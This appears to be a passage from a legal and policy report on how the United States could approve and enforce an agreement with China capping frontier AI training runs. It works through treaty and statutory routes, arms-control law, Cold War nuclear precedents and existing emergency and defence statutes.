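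Existing statutes seem little better. The export control law encourages coordination with other governments, but it covers goods and technology that go to foreigners, and a training run in Texas for an American company need not involve any such transfer. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 supports research cooperation with strategic allies, a description that fits an inspection agreement with China poorly.

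An administration might still claim that an existing statute was enough. The State Department often cites statutes that do not expressly authorise an agreement, generally without explaining how it interprets them. The Obama administration eventually relied on such statutes for the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement, a pact on enforcing intellectual property rights that it signed in 2011. It first claimed that the President could conclude the pact alone, partly because the pact would require no change in American law. After members of Congress objected, it argued that existing statutes on copyright abuse had implicitly approved the pact, but many legal scholars rejected that argument too.

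The administration joined the Minamata Convention on mercury in 2013 without a vote in Congress, arguing that existing law already let the United States comply. That argument would be hard to make for the example agreement, because no American statute caps training.

### The votes in the new Congress

Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats and Republicans 44 when the next Congress meets in January 2027, according to CBS News (2026). In the House, The Korea Times' *Democrats clinch historic House majority of at least 259 seats* (2026) counts at least 259 Democrats and at least 173 Republicans. Skinner (2026), in *Democrats may still win 3 more House seats*, reports that a recount in Minnesota and two December runoffs in Louisiana will settle the last three seats. If every member votes, the requirements are as follows.

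| | Treaty | Statute |
|---|---|---|
| House votes needed | None | 218 of 435 |
| Senate votes needed | 67 of 100 | Usually 60 to end debate, then a majority |
| Senators who can block it | 34 | 41 |
| Republican senators needed if every Democrat agrees | 11 | 4 |
| Democratic senators needed if every Republican agrees | 23 | 16 |

Senate Republicans could block a treaty or a bill on their own. They could defeat a treaty even if ten of them supported it, but could stop a bill only if no more than three did. In the House, Democrats could pass a bill even if 41 of them voted against it. Republicans would need at least 42 Democrats to join them to defeat it, however the last three races turn out.

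These figures understate the difficulty of the treaty. The example agreement needs a statute to bind companies, so its supporters would have to find 67 senators for the treaty and then 218 representatives and 60 senators for the statute. A congressional-executive agreement can put the approval and the domestic rules in one bill, so in practice the treaty route needs every vote that bill needs plus seven more senators.

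The two-thirds requirement is in the Constitution, but the 60-vote threshold is only a Senate rule. Mesa (2026) explains in *Chuck Schumer’s Victory Preserves Democrats’ Biggest Obstacle* that 51 senators can lower it by setting a new precedent. Chuck Schumer, whom Senate Democrats re-elected as their leader on 1 December, has refused to say since the election whether he would try, and Greene (2026) reports in *Will Democrats Seek to Reform the Filibuster?* that the party is divided. If they lowered it, Democrats could approve an agreement without any Republican senators' votes, but only if a Republican president had concluded the agreement and would sign the bill.

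Congress has a narrower way around the filibuster for trade agreements. Under "fast track" procedures, it promises to hold a vote on the finished agreement after limited debate, so a simple majority is enough. The Senate approved the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) this way in 1993, by 61 votes to 38. As a treaty, NAFTA would have needed 66 of those 99 votes and would have failed.

Fast track mostly moves the hard vote earlier, because the law creating the procedure can itself face a filibuster. The 2015 trade version passed the Senate with exactly 60 votes. An early vote could still help with an AI agreement, because American negotiators would know what Congress would accept, and China would have some assurance that, once it had made its concessions, a minority of senators could not block the agreement.

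### Can a statute replace a treaty?

If a president can always choose to seek a simple majority in both houses of Congress instead of two-thirds of the Senate, the two-thirds rule no longer protects anyone. Lawyers have argued for decades about whether the Constitution allows this choice.

Bruce Ackerman and David Golove defended the practice of approving international agreements by statute in *Is NAFTA Constitutional?* (1995). They accepted that the founders had not designed it, but argued that the Constitution had changed in the 1940s. The Senate had kept the United States out of the League of Nations in 1920, and during the Second World War many Americans feared that a third of the senators would block the next peace settlement too. In May 1945 the House passed a constitutional amendment to let a majority of both houses approve treaties. The Senate did not take up the amendment, but it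 began to accept statutes in place of treaties, including the one that took the United States into the World Bank that summer. On this account, Congress and the President can now use a statute for any agreement that could be made by treaty.

Laurence Tribe replied the same year, in *Taking Text and Structure Seriously*, that the Constitution changes only when the country amends it, and the 1945 amendment had failed. The founders gave a minority of senators a veto over treaties partly to protect states whose interests the majority might trade away. If a statute can always replace a treaty, a president who lacks the Senate votes can bypass that protection. One weakness in Tribe's position is that he offered no sharp test for which agreements count as treaties. The Constitution plainly recognises lesser agreements, since it forbids the states to make treaties but lets them make an "agreement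 or compact" with a foreign power if Congress consents.

In *Laws as Treaties?* (2001), John Yoo argued that an agreement's subject determines whether it should be a statute or a treaty. Trade agreements belong in statutes, in his view, because the Constitution gives Congress power over commerce. Treaties remain necessary for matters outside Congress's listed powers and for those it shares with the President, such as arms control. Practice supports his view, since presidents kept sending arms control and human rights agreements to the Senate long after 1945, which suggests they didn't think a statute would always be enough.

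In *Treaties' End* (2008), Oona Hathaway argued that Congress could and should approve by statute nearly every agreement that the United States now makes by treaty. The exceptions are mainly promises that Congress has no power to carry out by ordinary legislation. She thinks approval by statute is more democratic because the House takes part, and more reliable because Congress can approve and implement a promise at the same time.

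The example agreement is hard to classify under Yoo's scheme. It regulates a domestic industry, which points to a statute, but it also limits a technology with military uses and provides for inspections, which resembles arms control. Hathaway's exception would not apply, because Congress can regulate the companies even without an agreement. Only Tribe's argument challenges the use of a statute in general, and American practice since 1945 weighs strongly against it.

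Courts are unlikely to settle the matter. In 2001 a federal appeals court refused to decide whether NAFTA should have been a treaty, because it considered that a political question. The more serious risk is that senators who care about their chamber's powers would vote against the bill for that reason alone. Because 41 votes are enough to block it, a few such senators could decide the outcome.

### What presidents may promise alone

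The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce with foreign nations and among the states. Frontier developers buy chips and electricity in interstate markets and sell their models around the world, so a limit on their training falls well within that power. The Supreme Court has even let Congress regulate crops that people grew for their own use, because those crops, taken together, affected the national market.

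The President has no matching power over industry. During the Korean War, Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize the steel mills to prevent a strike, arguing that the troops needed steel. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court held that he could not do this without authorisation from Congress. Courts still use the test from Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion. A president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised his act and at its "lowest ebb" when Congress has forbidden it. When Congress has been silent, he is in a "zone of twilight", and the outcome depends heavily on circumstances.

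A president who concluded the example agreement alone would probably be in that zone. The Supreme Court has upheld sole executive agreements several times, but its main cases all concern settling claims for money or property.

In 1933 Franklin Roosevelt recognised the Soviet government, which in return assigned to the United States its claims to the American assets of nationalised Russian companies. One of these companies had deposited money with August Belmont, a New York banker. In *United States v. Belmont* (1937), the Supreme Court held that Roosevelt had not needed the Senate's consent and that state law could not defeat the agreement. *United States v. Pink* (1942) applied the same rule to a Russian insurer's assets held by New York's insurance superintendent. In both cases the President was using his power to recognise foreign governments, the conflicting law was state law, and Congress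 had not objected.

*Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981) dealt more directly with the division of power between the President and Congress. To free the American hostages in Tehran, Jimmy Carter had agreed to move Americans' claims against Iran out of the courts, and Ronald Reagan then suspended the lawsuits. Dames & Moore, a company that had studied sites for an Iranian nuclear power plant, wanted to continue its suit. The Court found no statute that authorised the suspension, but ruled for the government because Congress had long accepted such settlements, passing laws to help carry them out and rejecting bills to restrict them.

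This history provides little support for a training cap. Presidents have been settling claims since 1799, and Congress has built procedures around the practice, but no president has bound American companies to a limit on computation. The burden on the company would also be different, since Dames & Moore had to take its claim against a foreign government to another tribunal, whereas the Texas company would have to stop its main business and admit inspectors. The Court did not say whether the President's power extends beyond claims, and the Congressional Research Service knows of no later decision that directly settles the point.

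A federal appeals court has struck down a sole agreement about commerce. In 1948 the State Department arranged with Canada that Canadian potatoes would enter the United States only as seed, so that they would not compete with American farmers' crops. When an importer sold some for eating, the government sued. In *United States v. Guy W. Capps, Inc.* (1953), the court held the agreement void because the power over foreign commerce belongs to Congress, which had set a different procedure for restricting imports. The Supreme Court upheld the result in 1955 on other grounds, so the ruling has limited authority, but its subject is much closer to a training cap than the Russian and Iranian claims are.

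The President's lawyers could cite *Dames & Moore*, under which courts should be slow to read disapproval into Congress's silence on foreign policy, especially in a crisis that Congress could not have foreseen. If an AI system had just caused a disaster, a court might well give the President more room. His lawyers could also argue that he was protecting national security as Commander-in-Chief, but Truman made a similar argument in wartime and lost.

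Congress could also end its silence by requiring the consent of the Senate or of both houses for an AI agreement. It has done this for several other kinds of agreement, including one to join the International Criminal Court. However, a president who wanted to keep his freedom would veto the bill.

If the President signed alone anyway, the United States would probably still be bound by its agreement with China, as the Nigerian case suggests, even if a US court held that he had lacked the power to make it.

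### Applying the State Department's criteria

Within the executive branch, the choice of route begins with the Circular 175 procedure, named after a State Department circular of December 1955. Officials need written authorisation from the Secretary of State or a designee before they explore a significant agreement with another government. Their request includes a legal memorandum on the authority for the form of agreement they recommend. If the form is seriously in doubt, the department's lawyers may consult Congress. If doubts remain, the Secretary decides which form to use.

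The manual lists eight factors. The first is how far the agreement involves commitments or risks for the whole nation. The example agreement would limit an industry on which both economic growth and military strength may depend, so this factor weighs heavily against the President acting alone. The second is whether the agreement is meant to affect state laws. The cap does not target them, but letting inspectors into a data centre would require overriding state rules on trespass and trade secrets, so this factor also weighs against the President acting alone, though less heavily.

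The third factor is whether the government can carry out the agreement without new legislation. It almost certainly cannot, so the President would have to go to both houses anyway, which is the best practical reason to choose a statute.

Past practice, the fourth factor, is mixed. Agreements with intrusive inspections, such as the Chemical Weapons Convention, have usually gone to the Senate as treaties. But in 1972 both houses approved the interim SALT agreement with the Soviet Union. It froze the number of missile launchers for five years, the same term as the example agreement. Congress's preference, the fifth factor, is unknown for AI. The department would have to ask, and the two houses might well disagree, since the House has no vote on a treaty.

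The sixth factor is the degree of formality the parties want. China has seen the United States abandon a political commitment to Iran and would probably want a formal act of Congress or the Senate. The seventh is duration and urgency, and is the only one that clearly favours a sole agreement. The example agreement lasts only five years, and every month of delay lets developers train above the cap. But the manual refers here to routine or short-term agreements, and this one is hardly routine. The eighth factor is how other countries handle similar agreements. In many of them, parliament must approve agreements that impose duties on private companies, which also favours a vote.

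The case against a sole executive agreement is clearer than the case for choosing Congress over the Senate. A congressional-executive agreement seems the better fit, mainly because one bill can both approve the commitment to China and give officials authority over the companies, and because it needs 60 senators rather than 67. A treaty would make sense if 67 senators already supported it, or if enough senators would oppose a statute simply to defend the Senate's role.

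Approval by either the Senate or Congress would also satisfy the law that bars presidents from agreeing on their own to "militarily significant" reductions in armed forces or weapons. A president who signed alone would have to show that a training cap is not such a reduction.

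## Deciding whether a training limit counts as arms control

A president who wanted to conclude the example agreement alone would have to deal with section 303(b) of the Arms Control and Disarmament Act, codified as section 2573(b) in the U.S. Code's *Title 22—Foreign Relations and Intercourse*. It forbids any action "pursuant to this chapter or any other Act" that would oblige the United States to reduce or limit its armed forces or armaments "in a militarily significant manner", unless the President uses his treaty power or Congress passes a further law authorising the limit.

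Section 2573(b) therefore permits both a treaty and a congressional-executive agreement, and casts doubt only on a sole executive agreement. If a training cap is a limit on armaments, a president who signs alone acts against a statute, which takes him out of Justice Jackson's "zone of twilight" and into the category where his power is weakest. The Congressional Research Service (CRS) finds only one case in which the Supreme Court seems to have upheld a president in that category, *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015), and it concerned his exclusive power to recognise foreign states. But CRS also infers from *Dames & Moore* that Congress must restrict the President fairly specifically before a court will place him in that category. Section 2573(b) does not mention computation, so much depends on whether "armaments" covers what a training cap would limit.

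### How the wording has changed

Congress passed the first version of the prohibition in 1961, in the act that created the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. It covered any obligation, however small, to disarm or to reduce or limit the armed forces or armaments. In 1994 Congress rewrote the provision and added the words about military significance. In 1998 it voted to abolish the agency and give its work to the Secretary of State, but left the prohibition in place.

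The 1994 rewrite may have created a loophole, because the prohibition used to cover action under "this or any other law" and now covers action under an "Act". The President's lawyers could argue that it does not apply to a sole executive agreement, which rests on the Constitution and not on any act. The section would then only stop him from stretching an existing statute to cover an arms agreement.

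Congress probably meant the provision to stop the President from making arms limitation agreements on his own. In *Implementation of Standstill Agreement Pending Approval of ABM Treaty* (1972), the U.S. Department of Justice's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive on the law, reached this conclusion from the 1961 debates. The opinion concerned the older wording, but nothing in the code's notes on the 1994 rewrite suggests that Congress had changed its mind.

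The section applies only to actions that "obligate" the United States, so the President can probably make a political commitment on any weapon without a vote.

### Is a commercial model an armament?

Armed forces already use commercial models. In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each to adapt their most advanced AI to military work. That November, Anthropic reported that hackers it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used its Claude model to carry out most of an espionage campaign against about thirty organisations. With little or no redesign, the same model can help a bank find weaknesses in its own software and a military cyber unit find them in an enemy's. A cap on the largest training runs would therefore limit what armed forces can use, although its terms would not mention any weapon.

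Arms control agreements also cover things that are not themselves weapons. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited radars as well as interceptor missiles, and the Chemical Weapons Convention requires declarations and inspections of private plants that make ordinary industrial chemicals.

If the President asks China to accept a training cap because advanced AI could decide a war, he can hardly tell Congress that the cap has no military significance. He would have the same difficulty if he cited his powers as Commander-in-Chief to defend a sole executive agreement.

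On the other side, the statute refers to the armaments "of the United States", which most naturally means weapons that the government owns or its forces use. A model that the Texas company trains to sell to hospitals and banks belongs to the company, and the Pentagon is one customer among many. If military usefulness were enough, a limit on steel or aviation fuel would be arms control too. American export law separates weapons, which the State Department licenses, from civilian goods with military uses, which the Commerce Department licenses. The Commerce Department controls exports of advanced chips, and in January 2025 it issued a rule on the unpublished parameters of models trained with 10²⁶ FLOP or more, which it abandoned that May.

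A U.S. Department of Justice opinion about a nuclear reactor supports the narrower reading. Section 2576, a neighbouring section of the Act, required agencies to give the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency information about certain programmes involving "weapons systems or technology". The agency thought this covered the breeder reactor, a civilian power reactor that produces plutonium as it runs. In *Arms Control and Disarmament Act (22 U.S.C. § 2576)* (1978), the Department's Office of Legal Counsel disagreed. It read the phrase as "weapons systems or weapons technology", which excluded programmes that were not designed or intended as weapons.

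Later that year, Congress changed section 2576 to refer to "technology with potential military application or weapons systems", according to the legislative history in PocketLaw's *Arms control information*. Congress evidently knew how to cover civilian technology, but it did so in a section that only requires agencies to share information. It kept the word "armaments" in the prohibition, even when it amended both sections in 1994. The Act's definitions do not settle the matter, because the U.S. Code defines "arms control" as including limits on "armaments of all kinds" without saying what an armament is.

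For a cap that covered only commercial training, the narrower reading is probably right, though no court appears to have ruled on it.

### Including or exempting military training

The example agreement covers more than commercial training. Each party promises that nobody in its jurisdiction will exceed the cap, which for the United States includes the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and the laboratories that design nuclear weapons. They would also have to declare their large chip sites and admit inspectors. The United States would be promising China not to build a class of AI system for its own armed forces, which fits the words of section 2573(b) much better than a limit on a company does.

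Exempting military training would weaken, but not eliminate, the argument that the cap is arms control. The Pentagon buys its frontier models largely from companies, so a commercial cap would still restrict its supply. The exemption would also make the agreement easy to evade. The Texas company could do its 3×10²⁶ FLOP run under a defence contract and later sell a version of the model to the public. China could call any run military, and inspectors could not check the claim if military sites were closed to them. An administration that exempted the armed forces only to avoid a vote would give up most of the agreement's value for a somewhat stronger legal argument.

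Even a limit on armaments falls outside the section if it is not militarily significant, and the Act does not define that phrase either. Officials can count the missiles they would give up under a missile limit, but the loss from a training cap depends on how much better a model above 10²⁶ FLOP would be at military tasks than the best model below it, which nobody can reliably predict. That loss would probably shrink as developers learned to do more with less computation. If the joint technical body then lowered the cap, a limit that had not been militarily significant might become so.

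### What presidents have done with nuclear arms

Since 1972, presidents have limited nuclear weapons by treaty, by statute and without any vote.

| | Signed or announced | American approval | Means of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABM Treaty | 26 May 1972 | Senate, 88–2, 3 August 1972 | Satellites and similar means |
| SALT I Interim Agreement | 26 May 1972 | House, 329–7, 18 August 1972; Senate, 88–2, 14 September 1972 | Satellites and similar means |
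| SALT II | 18 June 1979 | None | Satellites and similar means |
| Presidential Nuclear Initiatives | 27 September and 5 October 1991 | None | None agreed |
| New START | 8 April 2010 | Senate, 71–26, 22 December 2010 | Inspections, data exchanges and satellites |

Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the two agreements of 1972 on the same day. The ABM Treaty limited defences against ballistic missiles and had no end date. The Interim Agreement froze missile launchers for five years while negotiators worked on a fuller treaty, and Aerospace Corporation (2021) calls it essentially a holding action. The U.S. Department of State cited this temporary purpose when it recommended that both houses of Congress approve the agreement by joint resolution, a form of statute. The agreement entered into force on 3 October, three days after Nixon signed the resolution (*Interim Agreement*,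 1972).

Congress used its vote to influence the next negotiation. The freeze left the Soviet Union with more launchers than the United States, and the Senate voted 56 to 35 for an amendment by Senator Henry Jackson, a Democrat, that asked the President to seek a future treaty without such an imbalance. The administration had argued that better American technology made up for the smaller numbers. "You cannot freeze technology," Jackson replied, according to an account in the Congressional Record (1972). The freeze had a similar weakness, because it counted launchers while both countries were learning to put several warheads on one missile. A cap on FLOP would also leave developers free to improve their methods.

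SALT I is the best precedent for approving a five-year limit by statute, but it required much less domestically than the example agreement would. Each side checked compliance by satellite, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes, and no American company had to admit an inspector.

Nixon and Brezhnev agreed to do nothing that the two texts would prohibit while they waited for Congress. In its 1972 opinion, the U.S. Department of Justice admitted that there was a "technical argument" against this standstill under the Act, but found it lawful because the President was asking Congress for its approval. Nixon could also carry out the standstill himself. Defence contracts normally let the government cancel for its own convenience, and his defence secretary had already suspended work on an anti-missile site in Montana. A president waiting for a vote on the example agreement could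 hold back the government's own training runs in the same way, but would have no contract to cancel with a company training a commercial model with its own money.

When the Interim Agreement ran out in October 1977, each government announced that it would keep to the limits if the other did. The Carter administration did not ask Congress to approve this, because it regarded its announcement as a statement of policy and not an obligation.

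SALT II replaced the freeze with equal ceilings. Jimmy Carter signed it in 1979 and sent it to the Senate, but he asked for a delay in January 1980, after Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan, and the Senate never voted. Ronald Reagan had campaigned against the treaty, yet he said in 1982 that the United States would not undercut it while the Soviet Union showed equal restraint. He complained of Soviet violations and dropped the policy in May 1986, and that November the Air Force exceeded one of the limits by fitting another bomber with cruise missiles. The two countries had largely observed an unratified treaty for about seven years. They could do so because each could count the other's launchers from space and each president commanded the forces it limited.

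George H. W. Bush arranged nuclear arms cuts without any written agreement. On 27 September 1991, as the Soviet Union was breaking up, he announced that the United States would withdraw its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons from around the world and take tactical nuclear weapons off its surface ships and attack submarines. Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar cuts eight days later. These pledges, known as the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, removed thousands of weapons from service faster than any treaty could have. But they included no inspections, and American officials later complained that Russia had not completed its part.

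SALT II and the 1991 Presidential Nuclear Initiatives are weak precedents for a cap on commercial training, because a president who can order the Navy to unload its warheads has no comparable authority over a Texas company training an AI model.

Barack Obama returned to the Senate for approval of New START, which limited the United States and Russia each to 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 missiles and bombers, as the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026) explains. Before the treaty could take effect, the Senate required Obama to certify that he intended to modernise American nuclear forces and that the United States would seek talks with Russia on tactical weapons. Thirteen Republicans voted for the treaty.

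### What followed New START's expiry

Joe Biden extended New START by five years in 2021 without a new vote, because the treaty allowed one extension. It did not allow a second. Inspections stopped in 2020 during the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. Russia also stopped exchanging data, according to Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026), although both countries said they were still observing the numerical limits.

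In 2025 Vladimir Putin offered to keep to New START's limits for another year if the United States did the same. Liang's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (2026) reports that Washington had not responded when the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. That day, Axios' *U.S. and Russia agree to observe New START nuclear pact after expiration* (2026) described a draft deal to keep observing the treaty, but said both presidents still had to approve it. Trump instead called for a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty" in a post quoted by DW (2026). His officials wanted an agreement that included China.

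Russia then promised restraint on its own. Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov told parliament on 11 February that a Russian moratorium would last "only as long as the United States does not exceed" the old limits, according to CBS News' *Russia says again that it will stick to limits on nuclear weapons* (2026). The Moscow Times' *Lavrov Says Russia Will Stick to Nuclear Weapons Limits* (2026) notes that this was a change from the week before, when his ministry said Russia no longer considered itself bound.

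The United States made no matching promise. In July, Vedomosti's *Рябков* (2026) cited Russia's deputy foreign minister as saying that Washington had refused to observe the limits voluntarily. In August, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) cited a source who said that the two countries were not discussing the matter and that Moscow saw no point in further proposals. In November, Russia and its allies in the Collective Security Treaty Organization formally expressed regret that nobody had taken up the offer, according to Sputnik's *CSTO Regret That Russia's Idea to Keep Status Quo of New START* (2026). These accounts come from Russian media, and the first and last rest on official statements, but they agree with the American reports that Washington did not accept.

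The declaration that Trump, Xi and Putin issued in Shenzhen on 19 November promised talks but set out no other steps towards limits, according to Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) adds that the declaration gave no timetable and that Putin said it would not force countries to comply.

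The two governments have not agreed on any informal restraint. The only commitment is Russia's conditional promise, which no inspector can check. American law allowed Trump to accept Putin's offer as a political commitment without asking Congress, much as Carter made his announcement in 1977, because section 2573(b) covers only obligations.

### The Senate's claim to arms limits

The Act allows Congress to authorize an arms limit by statute, but the Senate has said several times that a statute is not enough. In 1991, when it consented to a treaty on conventional forces in Europe, it declared that it intended to approve militarily significant arms limits only as treaties. It repeated this declaration in 1992 for the first START treaty. In its 2010 resolution on New START, it went further and declared that presidents may make such agreements only through the treaty power.

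These declarations have little legal force. A condition on New START could bind the President in carrying out that treaty, because he accepted it when he ratified. But a statement about future agreements on other subjects is the opinion of one chamber, and it cannot bind later Senates. To change the law, a text must pass both houses and go to the President, and the Senate's declarations did neither. Section 2573(b) went through that process, and it still allows approval by "further affirmative legislation". Congress kept those words when it rewrote the section in 1994, after the Senate had made its declaration twice.

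Their political force is greater. In 1996 the Clinton administration considered having Congress approve changes to the European forces treaty by statute, and the Justice Department advised that this was lawful. Senators objected, and Clinton submitted the changes as a treaty, which passed 100–0 in May 1997. George W. Bush at first thought he and Putin could cut their arsenals without a written agreement. In March 2002 Joe Biden and Jesse Helms, the leading Democrat and Republican on the Foreign Relations Committee, wrote to the Secretary of State insisting on a treaty. Bush signed one that May, and the Senate approved it 95–0 the next year.

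Both presidents gave way on agreements that nearly every senator supported, so they risked little by conceding. The same concession could defeat a training cap that had 60 votes but not 67.

### Advice on the example agreement

A careful adviser would assume that section 2573(b) applies to the example agreement as written, mainly because the cap covers the government's own military training. The arguments that it does not apply are reasonable, especially the one about the word "Act", but the President would gain little by winning on them because he needs legislation to make companies obey anyway. A developer facing a penalty would have a strong interest in challenging the agreement in court. If the President lost, the promise to China would still be binding, even though a court had ruled that he violated a statute by making it.

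The adviser would therefore recommend a statute or a treaty, and would not narrow the agreement to avoid the arms control label. In a statute, Congress can remove the doubt with a sentence such as "Congress authorises the President to bring the Agreement into force, including for the purposes of section 303(b) of the Arms Control and Disarmament Act." Congress can do this without conceding that a model is an armament.

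Before negotiations end, the President's staff should ask the leaders of the Foreign Relations and Armed Services committees whether they regard the cap as arms control. If enough senators would vote against a statute in order to defend the Senate's treaty power, citing SALT I alone will not persuade them, but it is the best precedent to cite because it had a five-year term and both houses approved it.

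China may also care whether the agreement is called arms control. It has traditionally refused to negotiate nuclear limits until the United States and Russia make deep cuts, although the Arms Control Association notes that Xi left this condition out of his statement before the Shenzhen meeting. Chinese negotiators might find it easier to accept a text about training runs and chips than one labeled arms control. American lawyers could agree to omit the label, since section 2573(b) applies based on what the agreement limits, not on its title.

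## Finding the legal power to make American companies comply

The example agreement alone would almost certainly give American officials no power to stop the Texas company's training run. The leading case is *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), in which a President tried to carry out an international obligation without Congress.

### A promise that American courts would not enforce

José Medellín, a Mexican citizen, was on death row in Texas for murder. The police had never told him of his treaty right to contact his consulate. In 2004 the International Court of Justice held that the United States had violated the treaty and owed 51 Mexican prisoners, including Medellín, a fresh review of their convictions and sentences. President George W. Bush issued a memorandum in 2005 stating that state courts would carry out the judgment. The Texas courts refused, and the Supreme Court upheld their refusal by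 six votes to three.

The justices accepted that the United States owed Mexico the review but disagreed about whether a Texas judge had to provide it. Under the UN Charter, each member "undertakes to comply" with the International Court's decisions, and the majority read those words as a promise that the political branches would act later. It therefore held that the promise was not self-executing and that only Congress, not the President, could turn it into domestic law. Texas executed Medellín in August 2008. The following January, the International Court found that the United States had breached an order to prevent the execution.

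Promise (a) of the example agreement resembles the promise in the Charter. It commits each government to "ensure" that nobody exceeds the cap, but it contains no direct instruction to companies and no penalty. Negotiators could write "No person shall carry out a training run above 10²⁶ FLOP", and the Senate could declare the text self-executing. A judge might then rule that the Texas run was unlawful. But American courts have generally held that a treaty cannot create a crime without a statute, and a treaty cannot appropriate money for an agency either. Congress would therefore have to pass a law to imprison violators or pay inspectors, however negotiators worded the treaty.

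### Where the President would stand

If the President orders the Texas company to stop anyway, the three categories in Justice Jackson's *Youngstown* opinion apply to that order just as they do to his power to sign the agreement.

The President's power is greatest if Congress has passed a statute that bans training runs above the cap and directs him to enforce the ban. A company could then argue only that the statute itself was unconstitutional.

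If the President signed the agreement alone and Congress has done nothing, he is in the "zone of twilight", unless a court decides that the arms control statute forbids what he did. In that zone, a court would look for signs that Congress had accepted such orders, as it had accepted claims settlements before *Dames & Moore*. The Congressional Research Service notes that even Congress's failure to object can count as acceptance if presidents have claimed the power repeatedly, but a President would have little such record on AI yet. The government restricted access to two models in June 2026, but only for 18 days, and members of Congress questioned its authority within a week.

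The President's position is weakest if the Senate has consented to a treaty that is not self-executing and Congress has passed no statute to implement it. In *Medellín*, the Court put Bush's memorandum in this lowest category of presidential power. It reasoned that senators who approve such a treaty understand that it will have no domestic effect until Congress acts, so a President who enforces it alone goes against that understanding. Senate consent would make the example agreement a more secure promise to China, but it would not let the President enforce it by order.

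The president would do better to find a statute that already gives him the power. Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues at the Institute for Law & AI, a research group, searched for such statutes in *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (2024). They concluded that a full system for tracking and licensing frontier training would almost certainly need new legislation, although several existing laws could supply parts of it.

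### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950 to supply the Korean War. Section 705 lets the President require reports and records from any person, and the government has already used it to ask about training runs.

In October 2023 President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies that trained, or planned to train, models using more than 10²⁶ operations, the same as the example agreement's cap. The companies had to describe the training, how they protected the finished parameters and the results of safety tests. The order also covered owners of computing clusters with a theoretical speed of at least 10²⁰ operations a second, about the speed of 101,000 H100s. Promise (b) applies to clusters starting at about a tenth of that size.

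Biden's order did not name section 705, but Bullock and colleagues infer that the government was relying on it, because the order repeated the section's wording and the Commerce Secretary described the reports as a survey under the Act. The department said reporting had begun by January 2024. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department completed a regulation on regular reports.

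In *Executive Orders on AI*, a brief for the free-market Mercatus Center, Mehra (2025) argues that Biden exceeded his authority under the Act. She writes that the Act is meant to ensure the country can produce what it needs for defence, and that reports on a model's risks do not increase the supply of anything. Bullock and colleagues find objections of this kind legally dubious. Mehra's argument seems stronger against demands for safety test results than against demands for a list of chip sites, because Section 705 expressly allows studies of industrial capacity. The Commerce Department regularly surveys industries that matter to defence, and it published an assessment of the American AI sector as early as 1994.

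So section 705 could probably help with promise (b), but there are two difficulties. First, the government must keep a company's information confidential if the company asks, unless the President determines that withholding it is contrary to the interest of the national defence. He would have to make that finding to give China the addresses of American data centres. Second, anyone who refuses to report faces a fine of at most $10,000 or a year in prison. The threat of prison might persuade an executive, but the fine would be trivial for a large developer.

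The Act may also have lapsed. In 2019 Congress re-enacted it for a term ending in September 2025, and section 705 is one of the provisions that expire with it. Officials could rely on section 705 only if Congress has renewed it since, and a renewal shorter than five years would end before the example agreement did.

The Act helps much less with promise (a). Title I lets the President put defence orders ahead of others and allocate materials and facilities. He might try to allocate the Texas company's chips to defence work, which would interrupt its run. But Congress wrote Title I for shortages, and the President must find that a material is scarce and essential to defence before he can control its general distribution in the civilian market. A training cap does not respond to a shortage, since the company could use the same chips for anything except a very large run.

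### Emergency economic powers after the tariff ruling

Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977, a President who has declared an emergency over an unusual threat from abroad may "prevent or prohibit" many transactions, which is the kind of power a cap would need. Violators can face up to twenty years in prison.

In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the Supreme Court ruled that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) did not let Trump impose tariffs. Six justices held that the power to "regulate" imports does not include the power to tax them, because Congress grants taxing powers expressly and IEEPA does not mention tariffs. That reasoning would not rule out a ban on training, since a ban raises no revenue and IEEPA does mention prohibitions.

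A ban would more likely fail on two other requirements in the Act. The threat must come wholly or in substantial part from outside the United States, and the transaction must involve property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. The example agreement would require the President to stop an American company from using its own chips in Texas. To meet these requirements, his lawyers might point to foreign shareholders or lenders and describe the threat as a worldwide race to build dangerous systems. But if a few foreign shareholders were enough, the Act would cover most large American companies. The official summary of the tariff ruling describes the Act's powers as tools for sanctioning foreign actors or controlling domestic ones "engaged in foreign commerce".

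IEEPA fits better when the developer is foreign. If a Chinese company rented chips in an American data centre for a training run above the cap, the President could probably forbid the contract. But that would fulfil promise (a) only for foreign customers.

### What the government ordered in June 2026

The United States came closest to licensing frontier models in June 2026, through two actions ten days apart.

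On 2 June Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (2026). It directed several departments to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, based on their ability to carry out cyber operations. The order cites no particular statute, only the President's authority under "the Constitution and the laws". Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing or permits for the "development, publication, release, or distribution" of new models.

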